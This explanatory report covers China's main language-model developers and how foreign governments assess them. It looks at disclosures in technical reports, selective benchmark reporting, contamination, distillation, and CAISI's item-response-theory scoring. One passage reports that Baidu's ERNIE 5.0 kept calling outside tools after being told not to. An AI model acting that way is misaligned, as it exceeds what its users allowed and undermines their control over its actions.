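# Chinese large language models and how foreign governments track them

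## Who builds large language models in China, and who watches them

A large language model is an AI system trained on vast amounts of text, and often images or sound, to produce text and carry out tasks such as answering questions or writing software. Chinese companies including Baidu, Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI build some of the world's most capable models. Foreign governments, especially the US government, want to know how good these models are, how the companies made them and what will come next, but much of the evidence comes from people who stand to gain or lose from the conclusions.

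### How the models work

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and a program that uses them to calculate which fragment of text should come next. These fragments, called tokens, are short words or pieces of longer ones. In the first stage of training, pre-training, the model predicts the next token in existing text, and software adjusts the parameters to make the next prediction slightly better. This happens trillions of times. Developers then train the model further, on examples of good answers and on tasks whose outcome a program can check, until it follows instructions and can work through a long job. Baidu published models from the two stages separately in November 2026. It first released ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base, which had only been pre-trained, on 33.5 trillion tokens (ChinaTechNews, *In Strategic Reversal, Baidu Open-Sources 280-Billion Parameter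 ERNIE 5.5 AI Model*, 2026). Less than three weeks later, it released a version with extra training for coding and office work (TechNode, *Baidu opens ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview weights with million-token context*, 2026).

The number of parameters is a rough measure of a model's size, but many Chinese models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only a small share of the parameters is active for each token. The state-owned operator China Telecom released one such model, Xing4.1-Preview, in early December 2026. It has 285 billion parameters and activates about 17 billion, as Chi and Xu reported in *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times. A model like this needs as much memory as others with the same total number of parameters, but far less calculation.

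Compute is the amount of calculation available for training and running models, and it depends on specialised chips and the electricity to power them. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, so a model ten times larger that reads ten times as much text needs about a hundred times the compute. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and Chinese developers complain of a shortage. They also have less money than their American rivals. Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution who testified before a US House committee in April, compared Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in three years with the $650 billion that four American companies planned to spend in 2026 alone. But ByteDance's managers were considering larger sums than Alibaba's, with capital spending of $70 billion for 2026 and $100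 billion for 2027, according to a Bloomberg report cited by two Chinese journalists, 邓 and 张 (2026), in *字节Seed首次分享大模型技术思考和路线*.

Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and run it. A closed model stays on the servers of its developer or a partner, and customers send their questions there. Journalists often call open-weight models "open source", although the developers seldom publish the training data. A foreign government's experts can test an open-weight model in private on their own machines. But nobody can recall the model once it has been released, and users can retrain it to remove the developer's safeguards.

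People compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks such as programming problems with known answers. Scores mislead when the tasks or answers are in the training data, which researchers call contamination. They can also mislead when a developer tests its own model and chooses which results to publish.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. ByteDance's model-building team, Seed, debated it and decided against it. Zhu Wenjia, one of the team's managers, explained why in a talk on 3 December 2026 that 邓 and 张 summarised. He said a few trillion tokens of distilled data improve a model quickly, but make it hard to tell whether the team's own pre-training was any good, and teach the team little about how to make such data itself. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, compared distillation to schools that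 teach pupils to pass tests, in an interview for DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026). If Neaher is right, a distilled model's benchmark scores can overstate how well it works, so disputes about distillation are partly about benchmarks.

### The developers

Frontier models are the most capable models available at a given date. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead their development in the United States. China has dozens of firms with competitive models, as Gul argued in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (2026). Nine of those firms matter most for this report.

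| Developer | Ownership | Main models | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | Public company; co-founder Robin Li holds most of the votes | ERNIE | Some open since 2025 |
| Alibaba | Public company | Qwen | Mostly open |
| ByteDance | Private; also owns TikTok | Seed, behind the Doubao chatbot | Flagships closed, Seed-OSS series open |
| Tencent | Public company | Hunyuan | Some open |
| DeepSeek | The hedge fund High-Flyer; outside investors since 2026 | DeepSeek V4 series | Open |
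| Moonshot AI | Private | Kimi | Open |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | Public company; began at Tsinghua University | GLM | Mostly open |
| MiniMax | Public company | M series | Mostly open |
| StepFun | Private; investors include Tencent and a Shanghai state fund | Step | Some open |

Baidu, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent can pay for models out of their profits from search, shopping, video and games. The startups can't, so they have turned to investors. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot AI together had annualised revenue of about $2 billion in the summer of 2026, against more than $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Chinese analysis, 未尽研究's *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026). Z.ai and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, as 杨 noted in *消息称阶跃星辰最快周一申请赴港 IPO，估值或达 120 亿美元* (2026). StepFun was preparing to follow in June, according to 智东西's *曝阶跃星辰或周一启动港股IPO！估值破800亿元* (2026).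 Moonshot AI reportedly filed confidentially in September (TechNode, *Moonshot AI reportedly submits confidential Hong Kong IPO filing*, 2026). These listings help foreign analysts, because a company that wants to list has to publish its accounts and describe its risks, though a confidential filing delays that disclosure.

Chan sees giving the weights away as a strategy to win users. Developers around the world can adapt a free model and run it where they like, and downloads of Chinese models have overtaken those of American ones on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. But the strategy sacrifices revenue, and American companies with closed models earn far more. Baidu took longer than most to release its weights. According to ChinaTechNews, Li used to call open-source AI a "wealth trap", before competition from DeepSeek and others changed the company's course.

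A list of nine leaves out other developers. Huawei, SenseTime and iFlytek have their own models. Xiaomi, which makes phones and household goods, has the MiMo series, and the food-delivery company Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund. Gul cites these scattered origins as one reason Chinese releases surprise even experienced observers. They also make it harder for an agency to decide whom to watch.

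### From the first ERNIE to December 2026

- 2019: Baidu publishes the first ERNIE, a model for analysing Chinese text rather than for conversation.
- March 2023: Baidu opens its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, to invited testers. The public gets it on 31 August, after Chinese regulators approve it.
- April 2023: Alibaba introduces Qwen.
- July 2023: Liang Wenfeng, the founder of High-Flyer, sets up DeepSeek.
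- January 2025: DeepSeek releases R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Investors wipe about $1 trillion off the value of American technology stocks.
- June 2025: Baidu releases the weights of ERNIE 4.5.
- April 2026: The White House accuses China of distilling American models on an "industrial scale".
- 16 July 2026: Moonshot AI presents Kimi K3, with around three trillion parameters. It is the largest open-weight model to date, according to Fortune's *China's Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* (2026).
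- 31 July 2026: DeepSeek opens its V4-Flash model to outside programmers in a public test, as Liu reported in *Chinese firms including DeepSeek, MiniMax unveil new AI achievements* (2026).
- November 2026: Baidu releases the weights of ERNIE 5.5 Flash, and Alibaba brings out Qwen4-Max.
- Early December 2026: DeepSeek publishes the software with which it runs models on Huawei's chips. MiniMax releases M4.

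### Where things stand

As of December 2026, the strongest models that the public can use are American, and the best open-weight models are Chinese. Estimates put the capability lag, the time between the release of a leading US model and that of a Chinese model of equal measured ability, at a matter of months. Chan told Congress in April that it was "several months or more", and DW wrote in July of "just a few months". Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next*, published in July after Kimi K3's debut, described the American lead as "all but erased", but its evidence was one ranking for front-end coding, which is programming the parts of software that users see. Managers at ByteDance are more modest. Zhu said that the company trails OpenAI and Anthropic by a clear margin. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff that it would catch up in 2029 or 2030 at the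 earliest, according to unnamed insiders cited in 第一财经's *张一鸣再发声谈字节AI* (2026). These dates are compatible with a lag of months, because a follower can stay six months behind for years. Zhang was also talking about when one company would close the gap completely, and he had reason to motivate his staff.

### Why governments want to know

Much of Washington's interest comes from export controls. Chan argued that the controls have slowed Chinese developers, but that the developers remain close behind, probably because of more efficient models, smuggled chips, computing power rented abroad and distillation. Customs officers can look for smuggled chips, and new rules for cloud companies could cover rented ones, but an export ban cannot stop developers from designing more efficient models. Officials therefore need to know how Chinese developers are keeping up, as well as how far behind they are,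 to tell which policy would widen the gap. Chan also expects the controls to speed up the growth of China's own chip industry in the long run.

Military and cyber risk is another concern. In April 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI capable of crippling governments and businesses was months away, according to Axios. The warning covered frontier models in general, but Chinese models stand out because so many are open-weight, which lets an attacker run them where the developer can't monitor their use.

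Governments are also customers. A ministry has to decide whether its staff may use DeepSeek's app and whether to buy from suppliers that build on Chinese models. Those suppliers may be hard to identify. Airbnb's customer-service agent, for example, relies heavily on Qwen, according to Chan's testimony, and a traveller who chats with it has no way of knowing.

Economic policy is the remaining motive, and the stock market fall of January 2025 made it obvious to finance ministries. Within days of Kimi K3's debut, President Trump threatened to block American access to Chinese models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned of sanctions over alleged theft of intellectual property, DW reported. Beijing called the threats "technological bullying". Whether either step would make sense depends on facts that were disputed at the time, above all how much of K3's ability came from distillation.

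Several kinds of public body track Chinese models. Testing institutes, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the US standards institute NIST and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), run the models themselves. CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025. Intelligence agencies seek information that companies and the Chinese state do not disclose. The US Congress has the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, where Chan testified, and receives annual reports from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission. Regulators have narrower concerns. The Bureau of Industry and Security in the US Department of Commerce administers the chip controls, and Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek in January 2025 to stop processing Italians' personal data.

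### What they have to go on

For any claim about a Chinese model, it helps to ask who made the claim, what they gain if others believe it, and whether anyone else can check it.

Developers' own reports are the most detailed source, but developers also have the most to gain from them. According to Chi and Xu, MiniMax founder Yan Junjie said at a company event on 6 December 2026 that M4's efficiency had risen 55-fold in two months. MiniMax benefits from such claims because it sells access to its models and has shareholders, and outsiders cannot repeat the measurement. Yan also gave M4 only 50 points out of 100 and blamed a lack of compute. That is easier to believe because founders seldom benefit from criticizing a new product, although Yan did promise a stronger version soon. Open weights make some claims checkable. Anyone who downloads ERNIE 5.5 Flash can count its 280 billion parameters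 but cannot check Baidu's figure for the model's training text.

Government testers run the models themselves and have no financial stake in them. But they work for states with a policy towards China, and a finding that Chinese models are weak or unsafe may suit that policy. Others can repeat the tests if the tasks are public. Often the tasks are kept private to protect against contamination, which occurs when a model has seen test tasks during training.

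Companies and research groups also publish public rankings. They want attention, and some want customers, but they have less to gain from any particular model ranking first. The more common problem is that readers think a ranking measures more than it does. For example, Gul pointed out that within a year of their release, Xiaomi's MiMo models accounted for nearly a fifth of all tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. But OpenRouter's customers choose models by price as well as ability, and most of the world's AI users don't use it.

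Analysts can track hardware through buildings, power lines and chip shipments. Some of it is also put on public display. Chi and Xu reported that in late November 2026 China Telecom live-streamed the status of more than 8,000 Huawei chips for three days while they trained its model. A state-owned company ran the stream and a state newspaper covered it, at a time when Beijing wants to prove that China can do without Nvidia. Satellite images let analysts confirm that a data centre exists and estimate how much power it draws, but not see what the chips are computing.

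American developers hold records of who used their models and how. Anthropic and OpenAI base their accusations of distillation on such records, but both compete with the companies they accuse, and outsiders see only what the two choose to publish. Axios reported that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said distillation could not explain away Kimi K3's performance. His remark carries some weight because the opposite opinion would have served OpenAI better.

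Chinese papers, patents, company filings and official texts are open to anyone who can read them. Most are written for readers other than foreign governments, but the writers still have their own aims, such as recognition for researchers and investment for companies. Filings are more reliable than speeches because anyone who writes a false prospectus risks legal penalties. Official plans are good evidence of what the leadership wants, but not of what engineers will manage to build.

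Intelligence agencies can in principle learn things that no published source covers, such as a model still in training or a private order from an official to a company. But they have budgets and reputations to defend, and few people can check their work. When the Five Eyes issued their warning in April, the public saw the conclusion but not any secret reporting behind it. Legislators on the oversight committees can ask for more in private.

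## What Chinese developers report about their own models: the case of ERNIE

Most of what outsiders know about the design of Chinese models comes from the companies that build them. They hold launch events, publish technical reports (long papers on a model's design, training and test scores) and post model cards (short descriptions) next to the weights on download sites. Baidu's ERNIE family is a useful case because Baidu has released some versions for free download and kept others closed, at one point doing both within the same week.

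### From ERNIE 3.0 to ERNIE 5.5

Baidu's researchers described ERNIE 3.0 in a 2021 academic paper. The model had 10 billion parameters and learned from a large database of facts as well as ordinary text. The researchers reported training it on 375 billion tokens using 384 Nvidia V100 chips. Readers can use these figures to estimate roughly how much compute the training took.

Baidu became more guarded about ERNIE once it was a product. When Robin Li presented ERNIE Bot in March 2023, he used recorded demonstrations instead of a live one, and Baidu's share price fell the same day. Seven months later, he said that ERNIE 4.0 was in no way inferior to OpenAI's GPT-4.

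DeepSeek's R1 put Baidu under pressure. In March 2025 Baidu launched ERNIE 4.5 and ERNIE X1, a reasoning model similar to R1, and immediately made both free for users of its chatbot, Fortune (2025) reported. On 30 June it released the weights of ten ERNIE 4.5 models, according to a Baidu (2025) press release. The largest had 424 billion parameters. Baidu also said that training had used up to 47% of the chips' theoretical speed, TechNode (2025) reported.

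Baidu returned to closed models with ERNIE 5.0, unveiled in November 2025, and ERNIE 5.1, which followed on 9 May 2026 (according to CnTechPost's *Baidu releases Ernie 5.1 with pre-training cost at only 6% of industry* (2026)). In November 2026 it went back to open weights with ERNIE 5.5 Flash, although it offered the finished version through its cloud service for almost two weeks before anyone could download it (TechNode's *Baidu opens API access to ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview* (2026)). The same month it launched two specialised closed models, one first built for its search engine and one for making videos with expressive characters. Li said at the launch that Baidu would keep working on a more advanced general model (赵, *百度发布两款应用模型，李彦宏：会持续研发基础大模型* (2026)). ERNIE 5.0 therefore remains the largest ERNIE model that Baidu has described in detail.

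### How ERNIE 5.0 works

Developers built many systems that handle images and audio by adding components to existing text models. Baidu's *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (ERNIE Team, 2026) argues that this causes a "seesaw", in which a model gets better at one kind of data and worse at another. The team instead trained ERNIE 5.0 from scratch on text, images, video and audio together.

Text, images, video and sound must all first become tokens. The model predicts text one token at a time. It predicts an image as a series of versions, from coarse to fine, producing all the tokens of each version at once. Video works the same way, frame by frame. Sound has 12.5 steps per second, each made up of several codes. The first code mostly captures what someone is saying, and the later ones add the voice and other detail. The team calls this next-group-of-tokens prediction, because the model often predicts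 a batch of tokens where a text model would predict one. Calling the system "one model" simplifies slightly, because separate programs turn images and sound into tokens, and a separately trained model sharpens the finished pictures.

In ERNIE 5.0's mixture-of-experts design, a router picks a few blocks of parameters, called experts, to process each token. ERNIE 4.5 had separate experts for different types of data. The model card for its largest version, Baidu's *ERNIE-4.5-VL-424B-A47B-Base-PT*, lists 64 for text and 64 for images. In ERNIE 5.0, all types of data share one pool of experts, and the router gets no label for a token's data type. Some experts still came to work mostly on one type, and the model used largely different experts for understanding images and for generating them.

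ERNIE 5.0 is also very sparse. Baidu says the model has about 2.4 trillion parameters, with less than 3% active at a time, according to The Decoder's *Ernie 5.0*. That is at most about 72 billion parameters per token. The largest ERNIE 4.5 model uses 47 billion out of 424 billion, or 11%. ERNIE 5.0 is therefore almost six times bigger but needs at most about 50% more computation per token. But at one byte per parameter, its weights alone would fill the memory of thirty 80-gigabyte chips.

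The most unusual part is what the team calls elastic training. Companies usually want a model in several sizes, and they either train each one separately or shrink the big one afterwards. Baidu's team trained the smaller ones inside the big one. Most of the time the whole model took part in training, but now and then the software skipped some layers, hid some of the experts, or let each token use fewer experts than normal. The parts that remained had to learn to cope without the rest. (The team gives the share of training with fewer layers as 25% in one chapter and 20% in another, a slip that outside reviewers might have caught.)

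The team tested the idea on an experimental version of ERNIE 5.0, which averaged 75.55 points on seven benchmarks. Limiting each token to a quarter of the usual number of experts lowered the average to 74.43 and made the model produce text over 15% faster. A smaller version with 35.8% of the total parameters and 53.7% of the active ones averaged 75.17. That drop is small, but the team had repeated the later stages of training on this version after cutting it down. In a much smaller test model with no such retraining, hiding half of the experts raised the prediction error noticeably, from 1.96 to 2.22.

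Three months after the February report, Baidu released ERNIE 5.1, which i-SCOOP reported is derived from ERNIE 5.0 and has about a third of its total parameters and half of its active ones. Those are nearly the proportions of the cut-down version in the report, so ERNIE 5.1 probably descends from that experiment. A foreign analyst who read the report closely could have guessed what Baidu would release next. The link also explains Baidu's claim that pre-training ERNIE 5.1 cost only about 6% as much as pre-training comparable models, because that figure seems to exclude what Baidu had already spent on pre-training ERNIE 5.0.

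### What Baidu disclosed, and when

Baidu presented ERNIE 5.0 on 13 November 2025, hours after OpenAI had updated GPT-5 to GPT-5.1. Baidu claimed in its slides that the model matched or beat GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at tasks such as reading documents and charts, but it published neither the raw scores nor full details of the tests (VentureBeat). A developer who tried the model wrote that its benchmarks "looked insane until I tested it" and reported that it kept calling outside tools after being told not to. Baidu confirmed the bug within hours.

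The full release came in January 2026, still without weights or a technical report. By then there was some outside evidence that ERNIE 5.0 was good, since it ranked eighth in the world and first among Chinese models on LMArena, which ranks models by users' votes. The technical report is dated 4 February, nearly three months after the slides and long after journalists had covered the launch.

The report describes the methods in detail, including the model's design, the learning rates, how the team divided the work among chips, and several new techniques for reinforcement learning. It also has long tables of scores for text, images, video and sound. It does not give the number of layers or experts, which Baidu had published for ERNIE 4.5. It describes the model only as "trillion-parameter", without the figure of 2.4 trillion, and omits the type and number of chips, the total compute and the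 cost. It lists broad categories of training data, such as web pages, books and computer code, but no named sources, and gives the amount only as "trillions" of text tokens plus an unspecified quantity of other material.

Without a token count, nobody outside Baidu can estimate the training compute. By the rule of six operations per active parameter per token, a model with 72 billion active parameters would need about 4 trillion trillion operations to train on 10 trillion tokens, and 17 trillion trillion to train on 40 trillion. Both amounts of data are plausible for a model of this kind. The team reports that each training step processed up to 56 million tokens, but doesn't give the number of steps.

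Baidu probably trained ERNIE 5.0 on fairly recent Nvidia chips. The team wrote memory-management software based on CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and trained with an eight-bit number format that Nvidia's chips have supported since 2022. Baidu also designs its own Kunlun chips, and would have had every reason to publicize them if it had used them for most of the training. The team divided the model's layers among 12 groups of chips and the experts in each group among 64 chips, so it used at least 768 chips and probably many more. The report doesn't indicate how Baidu got them, which is an awkward subject for any Chinese company under American export controls.

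### What other Chinese developers publish

DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai usually publish a technical report and the model weights, and they give the number of training tokens. This allows the rough comparisons in the table below, where the last column applies the same rule of six to pre-training. The Kimi and GLM models date from 2025.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Pre-training tokens | Weights | Estimated operations (trillion trillion) |
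|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE 5.0 (Baidu) | About 2.4 trillion | Under 72 billion | "Trillions" | Closed | Unknown |
| ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base (Baidu) | 280 billion | 14 billion | 33.5 trillion | Open | 2.8 |
| V4-Pro (DeepSeek) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | Open | 9.7 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | Open | 3.0 |
| GLM-4.5 (Z.ai) | 355 billion | 32 billion | 23 trillion | Open | 4.4 |

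The token counts still come from the developers themselves, and the estimates leave out later training and failed experiments. But an analyst can at least see that DeepSeek used around three times as much compute for V4-Pro as Moonshot AI did for Kimi K2.

The figures for V4-Pro come from *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026). DeepSeek has become more secretive too, at least about hardware. It named the chips behind its previous big model, V3, and published a famous estimate of what training had cost. But it did not name the chips it trained V4 on, as Chris McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, points out in *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. He adds that American officials believe DeepSeek used smuggled chips. DeepSeek's silence is what one would expect if the officials were right, though it doesn't prove that they are.

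Technical reports can also contain information that the company did not particularly want to advertise. DeepSeek's V4 report lists nearly 300 researchers and engineers as authors and marks ten of them as having left, which Chinese journalists quickly noticed (TechNode (2026)). For an agency that wants to know where China's best AI researchers work, such a list may be more useful than the benchmark scores.

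### How a company can mislead with correct numbers

Suppose two models are equally good, and chance decides which scores higher on any given test. If the developer of one model runs 40 tests, its model will win about 20. If it publishes only those 20, its model appears to win every time, even though each number in the table is correct. Outsiders seldom find out which tests a company ran but didn't publish.

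In Baidu's main table of 21 text benchmarks, ERNIE 5.0 beats GPT-5 on 12 and Google's newer Gemini 3 Pro on only 9. It does best at recalling facts and following complicated instructions, and worst at competition mathematics, where it also loses to DeepSeek's older V3.2. Baidu published the mathematics results, which suggests it was not trying to hide the model's weaknesses.

The ERNIE Team's written summary of its results is more favorable than its table. In a paragraph about reasoning, mathematics and coding, the team writes that ERNIE 5.0 "consistently matches or outperforms" GPT-5 and two other rivals on most of the benchmarks. ERNIE 5.0 scores higher than GPT-5 on three of the ten tests in those categories. The claim is true across all 21 tests in the table, but only because of the other eleven.

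The choice of rival models matters as much as the choice of tests. Baidu's team compared ERNIE 5.0 with GPT-5, although GPT-5.2 had been available since at least mid-January. It included no Anthropic model, although its paper cites Claude Opus 4.5. For ERNIE 5.1, Baidu chose different rivals for different tasks. According to The Decoder, it claimed that the model beat DeepSeek's V4-Pro on tests of independent work and came close to Gemini 3.1 Pro on tests of knowledge and reasoning. These comparisons don't show how ERNIE 5.1 would do against Gemini 3.1 Pro at independent work.

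ERNIE 5.1 scored just behind Gemini 3.1 Pro on a mathematics competition, but ERNIE had access to tools. A model that can run a program to calculate makes fewer mistakes than one that can't, so a comparison is fair only if both models have tools or neither does.

Developers can also let a reasoning model write a longer chain of reasoning before it answers, which costs more and usually raises its score. DeepSeek's headline results for V4-Pro come from its "Max" mode, which has the highest reasoning effort. A score list by handyai in *Model Drop* shows the main American rivals at high settings too, so DeepSeek doesn't seem to have put them at a disadvantage. But customers who use V4-Pro in a cheaper mode shouldn't expect the same results. Longer reasoning can also hide differences between models. DeepSeek-AI found that its much smaller V4-Flash reached similar results to V4-Pro on reasoning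 tasks when it could think for longer, but stayed behind on knowledge.

Contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data, is the hardest problem for outsiders to detect. ERNIE 5.0 scored 74 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, against 51 for GPT-5 and 69 for Gemini 3 Pro. Its size could explain the result, since larger models can store more facts and ERNIE 5.0 is enormous. Its pre-trained version also beat those of DeepSeek and Moonshot AI by wide margins on four other knowledge tests. But the SimpleQA questions and answers have been on the internet since 2024, and readers cannot check the team's statement that it kept benchmarks out of the training data.

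### DeepSeek's estimate of its own lag

When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, it reported that V4-Pro outperformed GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro on standard reasoning benchmarks but fell "marginally short" of the newer GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. From this it concluded that its development trailed the best models by about three to six months. The Next Web's *DeepSeek returns with V4-Pro and V4-Flash, a year after its ‘Sputnik moment’* called the assessment candid and unusual for a model release.

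This statement may not have hurt DeepSeek much, though American commentators have often quoted it because it looks like an admission against the company's interest. Anyone could download V4 and test it, so people would have found out within days if DeepSeek had falsely claimed to have caught up. Being a few months behind is also a good sales pitch for a model that is free to download and much cheaper to use than its American competitors. And the White House had just accused Chinese companies of copying American models on a large scale. A company in that position may prefer not to look like a threat, though there is no direct evidence that DeepSeek was thinking this way.

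The estimate also covers only reasoning, where V4 is strongest. In handyai's list, V4-Pro scored 57.9 on a test of factual knowledge, against 75.6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and a lag based on that test might be longer. On tasks that a model carries out independently, DeepSeek's internal tests put V4-Pro between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the stronger Opus 4.5, which was then about half a year old. DeepSeek also compared V4 with models that were already on sale, and Anthropic and OpenAI announced stronger ones, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, in the same month.

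All of these choices make the gap look smaller, so three to six months is best read as a minimum. McGuire considered that figure broadly consistent with other estimates, which put the American lead at about seven months. The admission was also convenient for him, because he wants stricter export controls and argued that V4 was evidence that the existing ones were working. A better check is for someone else to run the model, as CAISI did when it compared its own scores with DeepSeek's.

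According to McGuire, DeepSeek also made a more damaging admission at the time, that it could not offer V4-Pro to most customers because it didn't have enough chips. A company that sells access to its models has little to gain from telling buyers they may have to wait, so this is fairly strong evidence that DeepSeek was short of compute, at least for running its models.

### Why closed models are harder to check

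Anyone who can pay for the hardware can check an open-weight model without the developer's permission. In its model card, Baidu suggests running the largest ERNIE 4.5 model on sixteen chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, which a university or a government laboratory can rent. The testers choose the questions, the settings and the reasoning budget, and they can repeat the test years later on exactly the same model.

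Outside testers can't inspect the internals of ERNIE 5.0, and Baidu receives every question they ask it, which is a problem for those whose benchmarks depend on secrecy. They also can't be sure which model is answering. Baidu showed a general preview and a separate text version, "Preview 1022", in November. LMArena ranked "Ernie-5.0-0110" in January, and the technical report contains results for both "ERNIE 5.0" and "ERNIE 5.0-Exp".

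Because of this confusion, readers could compare test results for the November preview with Baidu's own figures for the later model. The testing company Artificial Analysis ran the preview, and LLMBase's *baidu Models* lists the results.

| Benchmark | Artificial Analysis, November preview | Baidu, February report |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 77.7 | 86.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions) | 12.7 | 25.8 |
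| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 85.0 | 89.1 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge and reasoning) | 83.0 | 83.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 81.2 | 76.2 |
| TAU2 (customer-service tasks) | 83.9 | 78.8 |

Baidu's score on Humanity's Last Exam is twice as high as the outside testers' score, but the outside testers got better results in the last two rows of the table, which makes the gap look less suspicious. Baidu may have improved the model in some areas between November and February, or the two sides may have used different versions of the tests. A researcher with the weights of both models could find out in an afternoon.

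Baidu also benefits from not having published the pre-trained version of ERNIE 5.0. Its team could compare that version with the pre-trained models of DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which are public, but neither rival can run the same comparison. By Baidu's figures, ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base scores 78.4 on MMLU-Pro, against 75.6 for the pre-trained ERNIE 5.0, with less than an eighth as many parameters. If those figures are right, Baidu learned in nine months to get more out of a far smaller model. Anyone can download ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base and test its score, but outsiders cannot check the score for ERNIE 5.0.

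## Government tests of what Chinese models can do

A government laboratory that tests a model itself doesn't have to rely on the tests the developer chose to publish. CAISI, the US testing body, has published evaluations of Chinese models since September 2025. Its duties include assessing the capabilities of American and "adversary" systems, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. NIST has since renamed the body CAISSI, but its tests of Chinese models carry the old name. The UK AISI has published tests of some of the same models, limited to their cyber capabilities.

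### How CAISI runs a model

CAISI first downloads a model's weights from Hugging Face and loads them onto cloud servers it controls. For the *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), those servers had Nvidia H200, B200 and B300 chips. The testers sent nothing to Z.ai's or DeepSeek's servers, so neither company could see the tasks.

Next the testers check their own work, because a wrong setting can lower a model's scores. They use the developer's recommended settings, allow the maximum amount of reasoning, and repeat one or two of the developer's published tests. CAISI (2026) reproduced DeepSeek's result for V4-Pro on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. With GLM-5.2, CAISI matched Z.ai's scores on GPQA-Diamond and on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition. CAISI had used a compressed version of GLM-5.2, which stores each parameter in eight bits instead of sixteen, because Z.ai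 seems to offer that version to its customers. The matching scores also showed that compression had not made the model noticeably worse.

The wording of a prompt affects a model's score. For the mathematics tests, the testers used a prompt from Z.ai to ask the model for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower without this prompt, so testers who wanted the model to do badly could have left it out.

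After these checks, CAISI ran the main tests on V4-Pro, using nine benchmarks in five domains: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI committed to the suite beforehand, so it could not drop a benchmark because of the results. Two of the nine are held-out benchmarks, whose tasks are private. One is the "semi-private" part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles that belongs to the ARC Prize Foundation and that a few outside parties may have seen. The other is CAISI's own PortBench, in which a model has to rewrite a command-line program in a different programming language, and hidden tests check whether the new version works. A developer can't train a model on PortBench's tasks but can train it on similar ones.

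In PortBench and some other benchmarks, the model works as an agent, running commands, reading the results and deciding what to do next. CAISI gives all models the same agent software and token budget. Tokens that a model writes count for much more of the budget than tokens that it reads. The shared setup makes the comparison fairer, but a model that needs many tokens to do good work may run out. CAISI's scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, tend to be lower than other testers' scores, and the agency names its budgets as one likely reason.

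### How nine scores become one

Averaging the nine percentages would say little about a model's overall ability, because some benchmarks are much harder than others. CAISI instead adapts item response theory, a method that psychologists developed to analyse exams. It treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Every model has an ability θ and every task has a difficulty δ. The probability p that a model solves a task depends only on the difference between them:

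p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of success. Statisticians call this approach the one-parameter model because tasks differ only in difficulty. The calculation finds the values of θ and δ that best fit the successes and failures of all the models. For the V4-Pro test, CAISI used results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks. Not every model has to take every test, because the tasks that models share link their results. CAISI can therefore compare a new model with one it tested a year before.

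The formula is easier to use with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A model's odds on a task are e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in ability. CAISI converts abilities to a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players, on which a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds. The zero point of the scale is arbitrary, so only differences between scores matter.

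GPT-5.5 scored 1260 on this scale and V4-Pro scored 800. The 460-point difference means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high (10^(460/400)). The table shows what that means for tasks of different difficulty.

| Chance that V4-Pro solves the task | V4-Pro's odds | GPT-5.5's odds | Chance that GPT-5.5 solves the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 1.6 | 61% |
| 50% | 1 | 14 | 93% |
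| 90% | 9 | 127 | 99% |

Each score has a margin of error of 28 points. If the two errors are independent, the true ratio is probably between 11 and 18.

The 14-fold ratio applies to single tasks. The total scores show much smaller gaps on eight of the nine benchmarks. On PortBench, for example, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and V4-Pro 44%, so GPT-5.5's odds of success were about 4.5 times V4-Pro's. On the ninth, a mathematics test, GPT-5.5 made no mistakes, so its odds can't be calculated. The smaller gaps are consistent with the formula because a benchmark usually includes some tasks that both models solve and some that neither can, which bring the two totals closer together.

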